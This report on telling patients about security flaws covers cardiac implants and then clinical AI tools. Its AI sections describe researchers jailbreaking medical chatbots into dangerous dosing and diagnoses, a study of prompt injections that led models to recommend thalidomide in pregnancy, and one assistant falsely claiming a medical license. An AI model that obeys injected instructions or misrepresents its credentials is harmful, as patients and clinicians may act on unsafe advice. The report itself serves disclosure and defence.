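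Single cases can't make up for the lack of good totals. A 2022 case report describes a woman who received a shock from a defibrillator that had not had the update. This does not establish that anyone attacked the device or that the update would have prevented the shock. Defibrillators give unnecessary shocks fairly often, most commonly because they misread another fast rhythm, such as atrial fibrillation, as a dangerous one. *Long-Term Complications Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* cites a trial in which 13% of 719 patients had at least one such shock within two years. Most of Abbott's active devices were still without the update in 2019, so some patients with those devices were bound to be shocked for reasons unrelated to security. To attribute a shock to the security flaw, doctors would need a record of the commands the defibrillator had received and evidence that one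 of them came from an intruder.

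## Should patients be told before a fix exists?

Until 2019, the FDA usually waited for a software update before it told patients about a security flaw. *CDRH Committee Discusses Challenges in Communicating Cybersecurity Concerns* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the agency acknowledged this practice in a paper for a meeting with patient advisers that September. All three of its notices on St. Jude's implants came with an update for at least some of the devices. The March 2019 notice on Medtronic's Conexus was an exception, because no update was available to patients yet.

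The custom fits poorly with what the FDA asks of manufacturers. The agency's 2016 guidance sets the deadline for informing users a month before the deadline for distributing a fix, so users should often hear about the flaw first. But a maker could arguably meet the first deadline by writing only to clinics, which leaves open whether patients should be told at the same time or only when the update is ready.

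### The case for waiting

FDA staff set out the main argument for delay in their paper for the September meeting. If there is no effective way to reduce the risk, they wrote, "prematurely communicating can increase opportunity for exploit", because it points attackers to a weakness they may not have known about. MedTech Dive quotes the passage in its preview of the meeting. The staff added that a definitive fix can take months to develop and test. A stopgap can itself be dangerous if it means patients stop using a device that helps them.

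Doctors also worry that a frightened patient might refuse an implant, ask to have one removed or unplug the home monitor. According to Cardiovascular Business, Dhanunjaya Lakkireddy and colleagues urged caution, in a 2018 paper for the American College of Cardiology, about depriving patients of remote monitoring when nobody had shown that hacking was a real clinical problem. William Maisel, who had helped lead the 2008 laboratory attack, was working for the FDA by then. In *Striking the right balance when addressing cybersecurity vulnerabilities*, he and three colleagues at the agency, including Paulsen, wrote that security needed to improve without causing patients and doctors "unnecessary anxiety and inconvenience".

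The argument against early notice is that it makes an attack somewhat more likely, gives patients no way to reduce that risk, and leads some of them to give up a treatment that is far more likely to save their lives than an attacker is to end them. If all of this is true, the notice does more harm than good until there is an update. But if patients can do something useful with the news, someone has to weigh that benefit against the harms without figures. The FDA conceded in the same paper that there was no suitable model for estimating a patient's risk of harm from a vulnerability.

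Another, more practical reason for delay is that the FDA may not know how serious a newly reported vulnerability is or how many devices have it (Abernethy and Schwartz, two senior FDA officials, in *Balancing Patient Engagement and Awareness with Medical Device Cybersecurity*, November 2019). That is a good reason to wait until the maker or the agency has confirmed the flaw, but not to wait for the fix, which may take much longer.

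### What patients told the FDA in 2019

On September 10, 2019, the FDA put this question to its Patient Engagement Advisory Committee. The committee is the agency's only advisory committee whose members are all patients, caregivers or representatives of patient organizations, according to the FDA's *CDRH Patient Engagement Advisory Committee*. The agency doesn't have to follow the advice of such committees but generally does, according to its announcement of the meeting, *September 10, 2019* (2019).

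National Law Review's *Cybersecurity Risks in Medical Devices Discussed at Recent FDA Meeting* (2019), which draws on the committee's official summary, reports that members thought patients should hear about a threat before there was any way to reduce the risk. They favored this for transparency and because patients might be able to detect harm. MedTech Dive reported from the meeting that the committee "resoundingly agreed" that regulators had a duty to inform patients even without a remedy.

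Abernethy and Schwartz wrote that the FDA had heard this "loud and clear". Patients had offered to act as a "boots-on-the-ground" intelligence system that could alert the agency to possible injuries. They had also said that they should not have to hunt for details about a flaw, and that the industry should bring those details to them.

There was less agreement about how to tell patients. Some people at the meeting thought the decision should depend on the type of device, Brennan reports. Some thought doctors should not deliver the news, and others suggested that manufacturers provide the updates. The committee liked the idea of a red, yellow and green scale to show how serious a threat was. When nobody knows how likely an attack is, the committee recommended explaining that uncertainty, addressing patients' fears well in advance and giving a balanced account of risks and benefits.

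This is direct evidence of what patients want, but there isn't much of it. The committee has a core of nine voting members, and people who volunteer to advise a regulator are probably better informed than most people with a pacemaker. Some participants were professionals, such as Bennet Dunlap, a health communication consultant, who told the FDA that "we do better with knowledge". The agency had also announced that it would summarize the roundtable discussions instead of transcribing them. Still, the FDA had asked its patient advisers a clear question and got a clear answer, so it would need a good reason to keep waiting.

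### Would a notice help an attacker?

According to the committee's summary, the FDA should consider whether and when to make a flaw public, since "bad actors" might learn of it from the media. Some members suggested writing only to patients with the affected model, whom makers might find through the unique device identifier, a code that shows a device's model and production batch. The headline of *FDA advisory committee suggests disclosure of cybersecurity risks* (McCarty, 2019) described the committee as favoring disclosure to patients alone. That goes further than MedTech Dive's account, in which some panelists wanted targeted messages in some cases.

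In 2017, Kramer and Fu wanted the FDA to avoid needlessly scaring people with other devices. Targeted notices would do that, but they would not keep a flaw secret. If Abbott had written to 465,000 pacemaker patients, at least one would surely have shown the letter to a reporter.

How much a notice helps an attacker depends mainly on its contents. A notice can name the affected models, describe the possible harm and give advice without explaining how to break in. Secrecy may also protect patients less than it seems to, because others may find the same flaw. Two separate teams, for example, reported the Conexus flaw to Medtronic.

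The government often publishes these flaws anyway. MedTech Dive reports that the Department of Homeland Security issued 63 advisories on medical devices between October 2013 and March 2019, while the FDA issued eight notices between June 2013 and June 2019. Much of the gap is reasonable, because the FDA publishes a notice only when it believes that a flaw could endanger patients. But anyone planning an attack could read all 63 advisories, so withholding a flaw from patients after Homeland Security has published it does little to hide it from attackers.

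Past cases also suggest that attacks do not soon follow a notice. St. Jude's patients spent 137 days with publicly reported flaws and no patch, and Medtronic's spent 315 days. There was no known attack on either group, though one could have gone unnoticed.

The danger from attackers is therefore a better reason to leave technical details out of a notice than to withhold the notice altogether. A short delay is easier to defend if someone could exploit the flaw over the internet against many patients at once and the fix is only days away. The argument for delay is much weaker if an attacker would have to stand near one patient and the fix is a year away.

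### What patients can do without a fix

Telling patients about a flaw so they can watch for harm makes more sense for some devices than for others. Someone with an insulin pump can look at its settings, check their blood sugar and cancel a dose they didn't ask for. Pacemaker patients can't see their device's settings, and the symptoms of a bad command, such as dizziness, are also symptoms of heart disease. Patients with heart implants would probably raise many false alarms and might miss a real attack.

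Even before a fix exists, patients who know about a flaw could help a little by watching for problems. They can ask the clinic to check the implant's settings after an unexplained fainting spell, and the clinic may then find a change months before the next routine visit. Christian Dameff, a doctor who directs cybersecurity at UC San Diego Health, told the committee that better-informed patients would be more aware of the signs of something going wrong. Patients are also unlikely to report an attack if they don't know it's possible.

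Patients who don't have the implant yet can do the most with an early notice, because they can ask for a different model or, if their condition allows, put off the operation. The claim that patients can do nothing is at best true of those who already have the device. Medtronic was still selling some of the Conexus models when it published its notice. Between the researchers' private report and that notice, some patients presumably agreed to have one implanted, unaware of a flaw that Medtronic knew about.

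### Fear, and news that gets out anyway

The worry that a notice will frighten people is harder to dismiss, and studies of anxiety after recalls don't settle it. Jay Radcliffe, a security researcher at Thermo Fisher Scientific, told the committee that the risk was a little like that of a plane crash, unlikely but with grave consequences. But patients usually find a security flaw harder to imagine than a plane crash.

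But waiting prevents fear only if patients don't hear about the flaw elsewhere. In August 2016 the news became public, and St. Jude's patients got their first advice from MedSec's medical adviser. An early official notice would have given them better advice from a more trustworthy source. The FDA has since acknowledged that patients may hear about a vulnerability before the maker alerts them and look for information online.

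Late notice can also damage patients' trust in the maker. A patient who learns that the maker knew about a flaw for a year may doubt its later advice, even sensible advice like keeping the monitor plugged in. This damage is hard to measure for security flaws, but a maker of heart implants had already kept quiet about a different kind of defect.

### Guidant's three years of silence

In March 2005, Joshua Oukrop, a 21-year-old student with an inherited heart disease, died on a cycling trip in Utah. His implanted defibrillator, a Ventak Prizm 2 DR made by Guidant, had short-circuited when it should have delivered a shock. The cardiologists Robert Hauser and Barry Maron described the case in the journal *Circulation* later that year. Guidant had known about such short circuits since 2002 and had changed its manufacturing that year to prevent them, but it had not told doctors or patients and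 went on selling units made before the change.

Hauser and Maron, who had treated Oukrop, urged Guidant to warn other doctors. The company wrote to them only in late May, when *The New York Times* was about to publish the story. The newspaper reported that about 24,000 people had the affected model. Guidant knew of roughly two dozen failures, or about one in a thousand devices. It said it had seen no compelling reason to issue an alert, because failures were rare and surgery to replace the device might be riskier than leaving it in.

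This is very close to the case for waiting, and parts of it were sound. Replacement surgery does harm some patients, and keeping the device may well have been the right choice for many of those 24,000 people. But Guidant compared the average risk of failure with the risk of an operation, even though the danger from a failure varied between patients. Someone very likely to need a lifesaving shock had more reason to replace the device than someone who might never need one. Only the patient and doctor could weigh the risks for that patient, but they didn't know about the flaw.

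Silence also denied new patients a choice between old and corrected units, which would have added no surgical risk. Guidant had both after the 2002 change, and anyone about to have an operation would surely have asked for a corrected one. According to the US Justice Department, Guidant later pleaded guilty to criminal charges over what it had failed to tell the FDA about its defibrillators. A federal court ordered it to pay more than $296 million.

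The Guidant case is of limited use as a guide to security flaws, because publicity might make an attack more likely but could not make a defibrillator more likely to short-circuit. Guidant also had a count of failures, including at least one known death, while nobody has a comparable count of attacks. The company was not waiting for a fix either, since it already had one for new devices.

The Guidant case counts heavily against withholding news of a flaw on the grounds that patients can do nothing or might make bad decisions, because some Guidant patients had good options. It also shows how long a manufacturer can stay silent if it is allowed to decide for itself when patients need to know. It does not settle what to do about attackers.

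### The FDA's advice of 2021

In October 2021, the FDA moved toward the committee's position. Its *Best Practices for Communicating Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities to Patients* recommended that device makers and government agencies communicate "as early as possible" whenever feasible, especially if a flaw may endanger patients. The FDA reasoned that early information may reassure patients, let them act sooner and help build trust.

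The words "whenever feasible" leave a lot of room for interpretation. The FDA accepts that a maker may need time to find out which products have the flaw, how severe it is and what would reduce the risk. It suggests moving quickly if someone is exploiting the flaw or there is a credible threat that someone will. It sets no deadline and concedes that it may not be possible to tell patients about every vulnerability.

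Much of the advice would have improved earlier notices:

| The FDA's advice | The FDA's reason | An earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| If patients need do nothing, say so | Patients may take silence for an oversight | Eight Conexus model families never appeared in Medtronic's lists of updates, and the company did not explain why |
| Say whether a step removes all of the risk or only part | Patients will know what to expect | In January 2017, the FDA told St. Jude's patients that the patch addressed "the greatest risks" but not what was left |
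| Explain what any severity score means for patient safety | The common scoring system was not designed to measure danger to patients | Homeland Security scored a Conexus flaw 9.3 out of 10, while Medtronic stressed how difficult it would be to harm anyone |

The FDA also recommends comparing the device's benefits with the risk and mentioning any risk in the fix itself. If nobody can tell whether an attacker has used a flaw, the notice should say that there are "no known exploits at this time", rather than "no exploits", and explain that the ability to detect one is limited. This matters for heart implants because an attack on one might leave no obvious trace. The longer wording is less comforting, but the maker won't have to retract it if someone later discovers an attack.

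The FDA's 2021 advice and its 2016 guidance are both nonbinding, but a maker that follows the 2016 guidance can avoid filing a report. The 2021 document offers no such incentive, and the FDA wrote in the preamble that it "is not guidance" and creates no regulatory expectations. A law firm's commentary on Mondaq suggests that a company's messages to patients may still affect how the FDA and others judge its response to a flaw. A cautious company might follow the advice for that reason, but a company that prefers to wait until its update is ready can do so without breaking any rule.

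### Testing the words

The advice on wording draws on a small FDA test of four security messages written by the agency and industry. The participants, members of the FDA's Internal Message Testing Network who stood in for the public, preferred short messages with the device's name in the title. They also tended to mistake a vulnerability's name for a device's, an understandable error because security researchers often give vulnerabilities catchy names. The FDA still recommends putting both names in the title to help people find the notice in a search, as long as it is clear which is which.

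Participants considered email, text messages and television reliable, but some dismissed social media as possible spam. The FDA doesn't say how many people took part or whether any had implants. The results help with writing a clear notice, but they don't show whether sending a notice before a fix exists frightens people or makes them safer.

The sample notice at the end of the document also does not cover the harder case of a flaw with no fix. It concerns a fictional insulin pump whose software patients can update, so the main advice is to install the update. A sample about an unfixed flaw in an implant would have been more useful, because it would have had to explain why a patient should keep using a device with a known weakness.

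The Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry group, built on this advice in its *Medtech Vulnerability Communications Toolkit* (2022), which it reprinted in October 2023. The toolkit contains a template, a glossary and a list of questions a notice should answer. It is for manufacturers writing to readers with no training in technology and at most a high school education. For example, it describes a patch as a "repair job" for software.

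Of the 18 people listed as members of the task group that wrote the document, 15 worked for makers of devices or drugs, including four from Medtronic and two from Abbott. The others came from the FDA, the government's cybersecurity agency and ECRI, a patient safety organization. To learn how best to communicate with patients, the group surveyed health professionals, journalists, security researchers, manufacturers and regulators, but it did not list patients among those surveyed.

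This may explain two weaknesses in the toolkit. It ranks the questions by importance and puts what a user can do seventh, after the maker's own actions, although the FDA had advised putting recommendations for patients near the top. It also lets a maker leave out any question whose answer is "no" or "not applicable". A maker with no advice for patients could skip the subject, although the FDA had specifically recommended telling patients when there was nothing for them to do. The timeline of the flaw is optional too, so a patient may not learn how long the company has known.

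### Consent before the operation

Some doctors would discuss security risks with patients before anyone has found a particular flaw. The Heart Rhythm Society held a one-day summit in November 2017 with patient representatives, manufacturers, the FDA and the FBI. The proceedings, published the following May as *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (2018), list the four topics covered: when to notify patients, whom to notify, how to communicate, and what to discuss. David Slotwiner, a co-author, said the society had found a gap in how clinicians and patients talk about the risk of an attack and the benefits of the device (Healio's *HRS* (2018)).

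The summit's paper, *Communication Strategies For Addressing Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of CIEDs* (American College of Cardiology, 2018), recommends that doctors educate patients before the implant goes in and before any announcement, so that patients already know that systems exist to assess and respond to a vulnerability. This would make early notice easier, because a patient who has heard that implants contain software that sometimes needs repair is less likely to take a notice as a sign of disaster.

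Tully and colleagues go further and propose "cybersecurity-informed consent". They see no reason to leave out the risks of a device's connections when doctors must already explain the risks, benefits and alternatives of an operation. They admit this would be difficult, because a doctor can give a fairly stable figure for the chance of infection from a blood transfusion but not for the chance of an attack. The patient may also have no alternative, because the best pacemakers are all likely to be connected.

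Many doctors also lack the knowledge to lead such a conversation. Kevin Fu told the FDA's committee in 2019 that people trained in both medicine and security were rare. Tully and colleagues suggest training the specialists who use connected devices most, or having the manufacturer explain the risk to the patient. Another option is an online consent form that patients work through alone. Handing the job to manufacturers would save doctors time, but a company has an interest in making its product sound safe.

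Another objection is that the conversation before an operation already has a lot to cover. This is a good reason to keep the discussion of security short, but not to leave it out. A patient about to receive a defibrillator needs to understand the surgery, the shocks and the follow-up visits, all of which are far more likely to affect them than an attacker. Spending ten minutes on hackers could take time from something more important, and could frighten a patient out of an implant they need. Two or three sentences would be enough to explain that the implant can be updated, that someone may one day find a flaw in it, and that unplugging the monitor or removing the device is rarely the right response.

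The clinic could also write down the exact model for the patient to keep, since many people who hear about a flaw in the news won't remember which device they have. It could ask how much the patient wants to know and how to reach them. Some people would rather hear only when they need to do something, while others would want to know at once, even before a fix exists.

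## What flaws have been found in clinical AI in use, and who was told?

The FDA's notices on heart implants show what the agency told patients and when, but there is no comparable series of official notices for clinical AI. Most of what is known about its flaws comes from journal papers, state enforcement actions and the blog of a security company that sells tests for AI systems. If the people who found a flaw told anyone before publishing, they usually told the maker. There is no public record of a maker writing to patients about any of the flaws described here.

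### Two closed tickets at Doctronic

Doctronic, the company whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah's first pilot, also runs a public chatbot for medical questions and employs doctors who see patients by video. Mindgard, a London security company, tested the public chatbot on January 9, 2026, and found flaws the same day.

Its researchers jailbroke the chatbot and got it to make false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, recommend methamphetamine as a treatment, and draft a note proposing three times the usual dose of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller. The note is the most worrying result because Doctronic sends such summaries to a doctor before a video visit. A false summary could therefore mislead the doctor, whereas a false vaccine claim would mainly mislead the person who had tampered with the chat. The researchers used test accounts and did not try to obtain any drugs.

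According to the timeline in Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)*, the researchers filed a support ticket and emailed Doctronic on January 23 to ask how it wanted to receive reports of flaws. A named employee replied that day, received the findings as a PDF and said they had gone to the internal team. On January 25 Mindgard received an automated message that the request was closed. It answered on January 27 that the problem remained and that it intended to publish. On January 29 it received another automated message closing the request. The next entry is March 3, when Mindgard published its post.

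The first press report, Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, appeared on March 4. It mentioned only the automated messages, which makes Doctronic look more careless than the timeline does. An employee had forwarded Mindgard's report within hours, and a support system may close a ticket without anyone deciding that the flaw is fixed. Still, the timeline shows no reply from a person at Doctronic after the first day, even when Mindgard said it would go public.

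Mindgard published its findings 39 days after it first tried to contact Doctronic privately. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives a company 90 days, which would have run until April 23, although Mindgard may change the period at its discretion. The post explained the methods in detail while, according to Mindgard's researchers, the flaws were still present. The timeline also shows no message to Utah's AI office or the FDA, either of which could have pressed Doctronic for an answer. Unlike MedSec, Mindgard had no short seller backing it, but it sells security testing for AI, so a dramatic finding is also good advertising.

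### How Doctronic and Utah replied

Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Axios that the company welcomed responsible disclosure. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot*, he said that Mindgard had tested the public chatbot and that the system in the Utah pilot was "structurally different". The pilot system takes medications from the patient's records, can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed, and checks doses against outside databases. It is limited to about 190 drugs, none of them controlled substances such as OxyContin.

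If the ban on controlled drugs works as Pavelle described, it is a strong answer to the OxyContin example, because it doesn't depend on what users can get the chatbot to write. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, replied only that his company could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed. Mindgard had not shown that anyone could get a dangerous prescription through the pilot.

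But Mindgard had tested the public chatbot, which people across the country could use, rather than the pilot, and Doctronic offered those users less reassurance. Pavelle said that a licensed physician reviews any prescription before authorizing it, and that the manipulated text had not changed how the system worked for other users. His co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said that a second AI system monitors conversations for risky behavior. Mindgard agreed that it had not altered the chatbot for everyone, but found that a false summary could carry over into the same user's later chats. It also suggested that someone might set up a misleading conversation for another member of the household.

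The two companies agreed that the flaw arose because language models cannot reliably tell the information they read from the instructions they are supposed to follow. Garraghan called the result "more of an indictment of the entire industry" than of Doctronic. Utah's AI office told MedCity News that it knew about such risks before the pilot started and designed the safeguards with them in mind.

Nobody appears to have notified Doctronic's users. The closest thing to a notice is one sentence in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a web page the state updated about three months into the pilot. The sentence acknowledges that an outside report "identified potential vulnerabilities under adversarial usage" and adds that the pilot's guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users. A patient who read the page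 would not learn what the chatbot had produced or that the tests had involved the public version.

A warning would have been more useful to doctors than to patients, because a doctor who knows that someone can plant a false dose in a summary can check the dose before relying on it. Doctronic's doctors are its own employees, so the company could have warned them internally without creating a public record.

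### What has happened in the pilot since

Later argument over the pilot has mostly been about ordinary medical safety. In an April 2026 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the program immediately, because patients who keep refilling a drug without an assessment may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the board's chair, Alan Smith, said he and his colleagues had learned of the program from the news. The state had therefore not told its own medical board about the system, or any flaws in it, before it went into use.

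The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explained that the pilot was in its first phase, in which a licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. This review protects patients against manipulation and ordinary mistakes if the physician reads carefully. But the protection is temporary, because the later phases loosen the review much as the Nolla pilot does.

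In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list and having the AI ask patients on blood thinners about signs of bleeding before each refill. It also wanted Doctronic to drop the statement in its terms that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Its memorandum did not mention Mindgard's findings. Perrone reports that by July the program had stopped renewing several medications, including a heart-rhythm drug.

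The results of the first five months also came out in May. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed the disputed cases, which brought the share of recommendations approved by at least one doctor to 97%. When the AI declined to renew, reviewers thought it was too cautious 31% of the time.

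Those figures are encouraging for ordinary use, but the sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic. The state has since begun an independent review. The results also provide little evidence about whether the system can resist manipulation, since presumably few patients were trying to deceive it. Seven months into the pilot, doctors were still reviewing every renewal.

### A note-writing tool in New Zealand

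Mindgard's other clinical case went better. Heidi is an Australian AI tool that writes notes of medical consultations, and about 1,250 doctors and other frontline staff use it in New Zealand's emergency departments. Its maker, Heidi Health, had instructed it never to suggest a diagnosis. On February 3, 2026, Mindgard jailbroke it and got it to diagnose an invented patient and to give dangerous information unrelated to note-taking.

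According to Mindgard's *How We Jailbroke Heidi Health to Abandon Its Rules*, Heidi Health answered the first message, on February 19, by saying that it did not engage with unsolicited vulnerability reports. When Mindgard said it might publish, Heidi's security team asked for the details the same day and again on February 22. Mindgard sent them on February 23. The team replied within hours that its new safeguards already blocked the jailbreak, and it gave the researchers a test version. Mindgard confirmed the fix on March 1 and published on March 18.

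This was close to normal coordinated disclosure. It took 27 days from first contact, compared with ten months for Medtronic's first Conexus update. Heidi's developers could change software on their own servers, while Medtronic had to update implanted devices.

Heidi and its largest public customer in New Zealand both played down the result. Green reports in *AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise* that Seb Welsh, Heidi's head of security, said the company had found and fixed the problem before Mindgard wrote to it. He called it a known property of language models rather than a vulnerability in Heidi, and said nothing could have happened to users. Sonny Taite of Health New Zealand, the public health service, called it a "minor issue" that had put no patient information at risk, and said it had shown the safeguards working as they should.

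Taite's last point is hard to accept, because the jailbreak had got past a safeguard. Welsh was right that a user would have to manipulate the tool deliberately and then act on the answer. But that user would be a clinician, and the harm could fall on a patient who had no way of knowing what the clinician had done. Mindgard's most plausible example was a tired doctor who gets the note-writer to suggest a diagnosis because the patient's details are already on the screen.

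Neither Mindgard's timeline nor Green's article mentions a notice to the 1,250 users or to patients. If the repair was complete, users and patients had little to do. A short message to staff could still have reminded them not to use the tool for diagnosis. Australian media reported that the country's medical regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, was reviewing Heidi.

### A controlled test of prompt injection

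Doctronic and Heidi were individual products, and Mindgard published examples of failures rather than a failure rate. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (*JAMA Network Open*, December 19, 2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues measured how often injected instructions made general-purpose AI models give unsafe medical advice. The team, based mostly at South Korean hospitals, scripted 12 consultations in which a simulated patient described a problem, asked for treatment and then asked whether it was safe.

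The main experiment used three small, inexpensive models. The researchers ran each consultation on each model three times with a hidden instruction (an injection) added to the patient's message and three times without one, for 108 consultations with an injection and 108 controls. An injection counted as successful if the model recommended the unsafe treatment. In October 2025, the team tried a refined injection on three of the leading models of the time. They tested only the most dangerous case, in which the unsafe recommendation is thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for a pregnant patient with nausea.

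| Model | Maker | What the researchers tested | Unsafe advice after injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 12 consultations, three times each | 36 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Google | 12 consultations, three times each | 36 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic | 12 consultations, three times each | 30 of 36 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Thalidomide case, five times | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Thalidomide case, five times | 5 of 5 |
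| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | Thalidomide case, five times | 4 of 5 |

Injections succeeded in 94.4% of the main trials. The models gave the same kind of advice in only 3.7% of the controls, so the injected text was clearly responsible. In 69.4% of the injected consultations, the bad advice remained two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety. The figures by severity are less dependable, because Lee and colleagues classed five scenarios as extremely harmful, which should have produced 45 attempts, but they report only 36, of which 33 succeeded.

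The success rates are for models from 2024 and 2025. By December 2026 all three companies had newer ones, including OpenAI's GPT-6.2, Google's Gemini 4 and Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models, and the old rates can't be applied to them. But a clinical product may keep using an older model after its supplier has released a better one, and patients seldom know which model they are talking to.

The experiment also tested the models without the checks that a deployer might add, such as a limited list of drugs or a doctor's review. The refined attack assumed that malicious code was already running in the patient's browser. An intruder with that access could change the words on the screen directly, so the result is better evidence of how models treat injected text than of how patients are likely to be harmed. Lee and colleagues describe other routes, such as text hidden in a document that the AI reads,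 where the model's own resistance would matter more.

The researchers left the working prompt injections out of the paper but offered them to journal editors and qualified reviewers on request. They do not report warning OpenAI, Google or Anthropic before publication. There was also no obvious group of patients to notify, because many products can use the same model.

### A thousand conversations in the open

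Madrid-García and Rujas (2026), in *When RAG Chatbots Expose Their Backend*, examined a public chatbot that answered patients' questions about a disease using eight documents. They found that anyone could retrieve its 1,000 most recent conversations without logging in. These conversations covered several months and included patients' questions, the chatbot's answers and timestamps. According to its published description, the chatbot did not store chat histories.

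The main flaw was in the website around the AI model, which exposed the model's internal instructions and the conversations. The model mostly did not reveal its instructions when asked for them directly, so a safety test that checked only the chatbot's answers would have missed the flaw.

The two researchers reported the flaw confidentially to the developers in April 2026, and the chatbot went offline during repairs. Their paper, dated May 4, does not name the chatbot, its developers or the disease, because the researchers wanted to prevent misuse and avoid damaging patients' trust in digital health tools. They also did not copy patients' messages into the paper or try to identify anyone.

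This was careful work for the product's security, but it left patients uninformed. Someone who had asked the chatbot an embarrassing question could read the paper without realizing it was about their own conversation. Only the developers could tell them, and Madrid-García and Rujas mention no such notice. Sending one might have been difficult because the records contained no direct identifiers, but the developers could have posted a message on the chatbot's website. Nobody knows whether someone else had found the conversations first, because the researchers did not look at the server's logs.

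This would probably have counted as a controlled risk under the FDA's standard for devices, but patients might well disagree. People ask chatbots about things they would hesitate to tell a doctor, and these users had an explicit promise that the developers would not keep what they wrote.

### Flaws that need no attacker

An AI tool can also fail patients when everyone uses it as intended. The best-known example is a tool that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold it to hospitals, and hundreds in the US had adopted it by June 2021, when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of it in *JAMA Internal Medicine*.

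Researchers applied the scores from Epic's sepsis tool to 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them, and at the alert level the researchers examined, the tool missed 67% of those cases. It would also have raised an alert in 18% of all stays, so doctors would have had many false alarms. On a standard measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is perfect, the tool scored 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

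Epic disputed the study, arguing that hospitals need to adjust the tool to their own patients. In October 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the tool and was advising hospitals to train the new version on their own data before using it. The 2021 figures therefore apply to the earlier version.

Clinicians learned of the problem mainly from a journal and the press, after the score had been in use for years. Patients were even less likely to hear about it, because the score ran in the background and few would have known that their hospital used one. No hacker was involved, so the usual routine of a private report followed by a patch did not apply. The researchers needed thousands of patient records to see the flaw, and a doctor who saw one missed case could not have told whether it was part of a pattern.

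The second case was a dispute over what a maker had told its customers. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals an AI product that summarized patients' conditions and treatment, and at least four major Texas hospitals were using it. The company advertised that the product's "severe hallucination rate", the rate of seriously false statements in its summaries, was below 0.001%, or one in 100,000.

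The Texas attorney general investigated and concluded that these figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled the hospitals. The state announced a settlement with Pieces on September 18, 2024. It imposed no fine, but for five years Pieces must explain how it calculates any accuracy figures it advertises and tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its figures.

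A hospital that believes an error occurs once in 100,000 summaries has little reason to check them closely, so an inflated accuracy claim can undermine the clinician review on which such products depend. The settlement gives hospitals better information, but it did not require anyone to contact patients whose earlier summaries might have contained mistakes. The state did not identify any patient whom a mistake had injured.

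AI can also make false claims itself, as with the supposedly licensed chatbots in Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI. The platform has more than 20 million monthly users, according to Athni, and one of the laws the state relies on allows a court to stop unlawful medical practice even if no patient has been harmed. Mindgard's *Claude AI Falsely Presented Itself as a Licensed Medical Professional* describes similar behavior in Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general assistant that, without a jailbreak, claimed to have a Pennsylvania medical license and assessed a suspicious mole. Neither is a clinical product, but a person worried about a mole may not care about that distinction. The most useful warning for that person would appear in the conversation when the chatbot claims to be a doctor.

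### Who learned of each flaw, and when

No one can say how long the maker had known about the flaw in the older cases, because there was no private report to date it from. "None known" in the last column means there is no public record of a notice, though a company may have written to some customers privately.

| Product | Who found the flaw | When the maker knew | When the public knew | Notice to clinicians or patients |
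|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's sepsis tool | University of Michigan researchers | Not public | June 2021 | None known to patients; clinicians could read the study |
| Pieces Technologies' summaries | Texas attorney general | Not public | September 18, 2024 | Settlement requires disclosures to hospitals; none known to patients |
| Six general-purpose AI models | Lee and colleagues | Not reported | December 19, 2025 | None known |
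| Doctronic's public chatbot | Mindgard | January 23, 2026 | March 3, 2026 | None known, apart from a sentence on a state web page |
| Heidi's note-writing tool | Mindgard | February 23, 2026, or earlier by the company's account | March 18, 2026 | None known |
| Unnamed patient chatbot | Madrid-García and Rujas | April 2026 | May 2026, without the product's name | None known |
| Character.AI's "licensed" chatbots | State of Pennsylvania | Not public | May 2026 | None known |

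## What must makers of clinical AI tell users about a flaw today?

No American law makes a company tell patients about every flaw in its clinical AI. Its duties to report flaws to others depend mostly on whether the product is a medical device. If it is, the company's main duties are to the FDA. If it isn't, the remaining rules cover particular problems such as leaked records or false advertising, and the company may not have to disclose a flaw that falls outside them. European law goes further in one respect by requiring some makers to warn users directly, and those users can include patients.

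### Where device law stops

In 2016 Congress removed five kinds of software from device law. An FDA slide lists them as administrative support for a health facility, general wellness, electronic patient records, the storage and display of data, and some clinical decision support.

Decision support is the hardest of these to define. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a nonbinding guidance document, explains the four tests in the law. Software stays outside device law only if it passes all of them:

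1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns from sensors, such as a continuous heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that nobody has to rely mainly on the software.

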